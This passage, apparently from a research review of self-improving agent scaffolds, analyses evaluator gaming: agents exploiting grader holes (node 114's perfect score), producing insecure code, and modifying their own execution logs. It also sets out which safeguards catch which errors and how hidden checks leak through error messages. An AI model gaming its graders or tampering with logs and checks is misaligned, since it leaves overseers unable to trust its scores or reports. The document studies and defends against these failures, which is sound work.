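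where *z*₀ is the first draft. A draft that starts at 0.6 can gain no more than 0.4 over all later rounds, so the gains must eventually shrink towards zero.

The argument about scaffolds adds two assumptions. One is that rewriting a scaffold can widen the range of changes an agent can make, for example by giving it a script that isolates an unreliable test. The other is that each frozen model has a maximum quality that no scaffold it can build will exceed. Together they imply that quality has a ceiling when the model is frozen, but may not rise steadily towards it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have not measured either assumption.

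They conclude that auditors should track changes to the scaffold as well as the model. By their reading, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI mostly trigger new assessments after training, although OpenAI's also covers agentic systems that are substantially more capable. A scaffold could therefore improve considerably between assessments.

Their experiments do not test this hypothesis. On 55 software repair tasks, the average gain per round with Claude Sonnet fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029, but the agents revised patches while their scaffold stayed the same. Fewer tasks also remained unsolved after each round, and those were harder. In a separate dataset, programmers who worked before AI tools were available made smaller changes as their sessions went on, just as AI-assisted programmers did. Levelling off is therefore weak evidence that the model sets a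 ceiling. The researchers propose holding the model fixed and adding capabilities to the scaffold one at a time, but they have not run that experiment.

The argument must be applied to evaluator gaming with care because *V* stands for true quality, which a loop cannot observe. A ceiling on true quality does not limit the error in the score. Node 114, for example, reached the maximum score with no sign that it had solved the underlying problem. A score can also level off because an exploit has reached the maximum.

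The practical recommendation still holds despite this objection. In all eight cases in the table, the model's weights stayed fixed, so an auditor who checked only the weights would have found nothing to investigate. Measuring how much a scaffold has added to an agent's capabilities would not be enough either, because Node 114's edit, for instance, added none.

### Which safeguards catch which errors

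Safeguards against one kind of error often do nothing about another.

| Safeguard | Random error | Fixed hole | Error created by an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden checks | No effect | Makes the hole harder to find | Hinders planned edits, not accidental ones |
| Restored scoring files | No effect | No effect | Reverses edits to those files only |
| Held-out tests | Give a fairer estimate of the winner | Work if the new tasks do not trigger the hole | Work if scoring does not use the altered records |
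| Separate proposer and grader | No effect | Little effect if the grader has the hole | Stops the proposer from approving its own edit |
| Audits of edits | No effect | Can expose a visible exploit | Can expose the change itself |

Hiding an evaluator's checks is of limited use if error messages reveal what they contain. Raw error output may have exposed hidden checks this way in the Harmony Harness variant that produced insecure code.

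Restoring the scoring files prevents tampering with the grader but cannot fix a weak test, as the same variant shows. Google Cloud's guidance also recommends searching evolved programs for functions that could inspect or change their environment, and treating a run that finishes in microseconds as a sign of a stored answer.

Shah and Kathrotia distinguish prevention from detection. Read-only storage enforced by the operating system blocks direct changes to graders and logs, while tracking where memories and learned rules came from only helps people notice a problem afterwards. They also cite research in which agents in commercial coding products could modify or delete their own execution logs.

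Held-out tests revealed that the Darwin Gödel Machine had fitted its repair recipes to one set of bugs. Such tests can also show that a suspicion of overfitting was excessive. Shah and Kathrotia compared their controlled loop with a rewrite of the whole scaffold that had no validation step. The rewrite solved 17 of 40 held-out tasks and the controlled version solved 16, so there is no sign that the rewrite's gain came from overfitting. Its main drawback was that it used nearly ten times as many tokens per task. When they moved both scaffolds to a stronger model, the rewrite solved 12 tasks and the controlled version solved 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

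*Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* (Melnyk and Dai, 2026) describes a Google tool that uses separate programs to propose fixes and to grade them. Melnyk and Dai say that an optimizer that grades itself learns to game the metric, but they report no experiment comparing self-grading with separate grading. Separation was not enough in Wahi's loop with the standard wording, where an independent judge still rewarded the wrong thing.

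Their advice to trust changes between runs more than absolute scores needs a similar qualification. A judge that overrates every version by 10 points will still measure the difference between two versions correctly. But if one version has learned to exploit the judge, the measured difference will be wrong. The misleading rise in Wahi's standard-wording case was a change between runs.

Melnyk and Dai's own example suggests that reporting yes-or-no measures separately is a partial remedy, because a gain on one measure is then harder to mistake for success on another. They wanted to know whether a travel agent's final plan respected changes that a user made during the conversation. In one case, a general AI judge detected that the plan did not, but still gave the agent 0.80 because four other criteria had passed. A separate yes-or-no measure made it possible to count this failure.

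Audits of edits are the only safeguard in the table that directly examines how a version changed. They are particularly suited to created errors, because the cause must appear in the edit. However, harmful changes are hard to tell from ordinary ones. Wang, Zhang and Shao trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to audit scaffold changes. It detected 83.4% of the planted tampering but also flagged 81.2% of the planted harmless edits, so its warnings were nearly useless. The best general-purpose models did far better, but auditing still requires knowing what the evaluator depends on, as node 114's harmless-looking edit illustrates.

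Testing the evaluator on answers with known results would complement all of these. Before scoring any agents, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran their grader on 50 patches they knew to be correct. It rejected 23, and they traced the failures to five faults in their own code. Without this check, they would have blamed the model. Testing correct answers reveals only false failures, so finding the false passes that gaming relies on also requires known bad answers, and developers have to think of ones the grader would wrongly accept.

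### Whether better engineering can close the gap

Every documented failure looks fixable afterwards, which supports treating evaluator errors as an engineering problem. A program can flatten two arrays before comparing them, reject an unreadable judgement, or record tool calls on a server that the agent does not control. Shah and Kathrotia make this a general rule: a scaffold that can change must never control its own permissions, grader or audit logs. A loop that fully enforced this rule would prevent the kind of direct tampering that Yu and colleagues observed.

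The opposing view is that each of these repairs fixes a known weakness. The next task needs a new evaluator with its own weaknesses, and a loop may try hundreds of edits against it. Wang and Huang's proof supports a modest version of this argument. Some distortion will remain as long as the evaluator omits something important and the score influences the agent.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues (2022) call a pair of reward functions hackable if a change in behaviour can raise the reward an agent optimizes while lowering the reward its designer cares about. If the agent can vary its behaviour continuously, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all behaviours identically or one of them is constant, and so useless as a guide.

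The result changes when the agent has a finite set of possible behaviours. Skalse and colleagues prove that a designer's reward then always has an imperfect but unhackable substitute. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding a condition that excludes sets of behaviours that differ along only one line. A loop that tests 80 scaffolds has a finite set, as does one limited to programs below a certain length.

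The theorem shows that a safe substitute exists, but building one may require knowing the true reward, and developers use a substitute because they can't measure the true reward directly. They also have to choose the evaluator before they know which scaffolds the loop will write. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar impossibility result for agents that exploit errors in a learned model of their environment, and finds no matching guarantee for finite sets. This could affect loops that test changes in a learned simulator to save money.

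Which side is right depends largely on the kind of error. More runs and fresh tasks can make random error as small as the budget allows. Engineers can rule out most created errors by taking graders and records out of the scaffold's reach, although some records, such as an agent's account of its reasoning, have no outside source. Fixed holes are the hardest to eliminate. When a task has a complete formal specification, such as a precise mathematical condition that a program must satisfy, a proof checker may leave almost nothing to exploit. But there is no complete list of what could be wrong with a contract review or a secure program. Developers can improve the evaluator so that the remaining holes are smaller and harder to find, but they cannot know that they have closed the last one.
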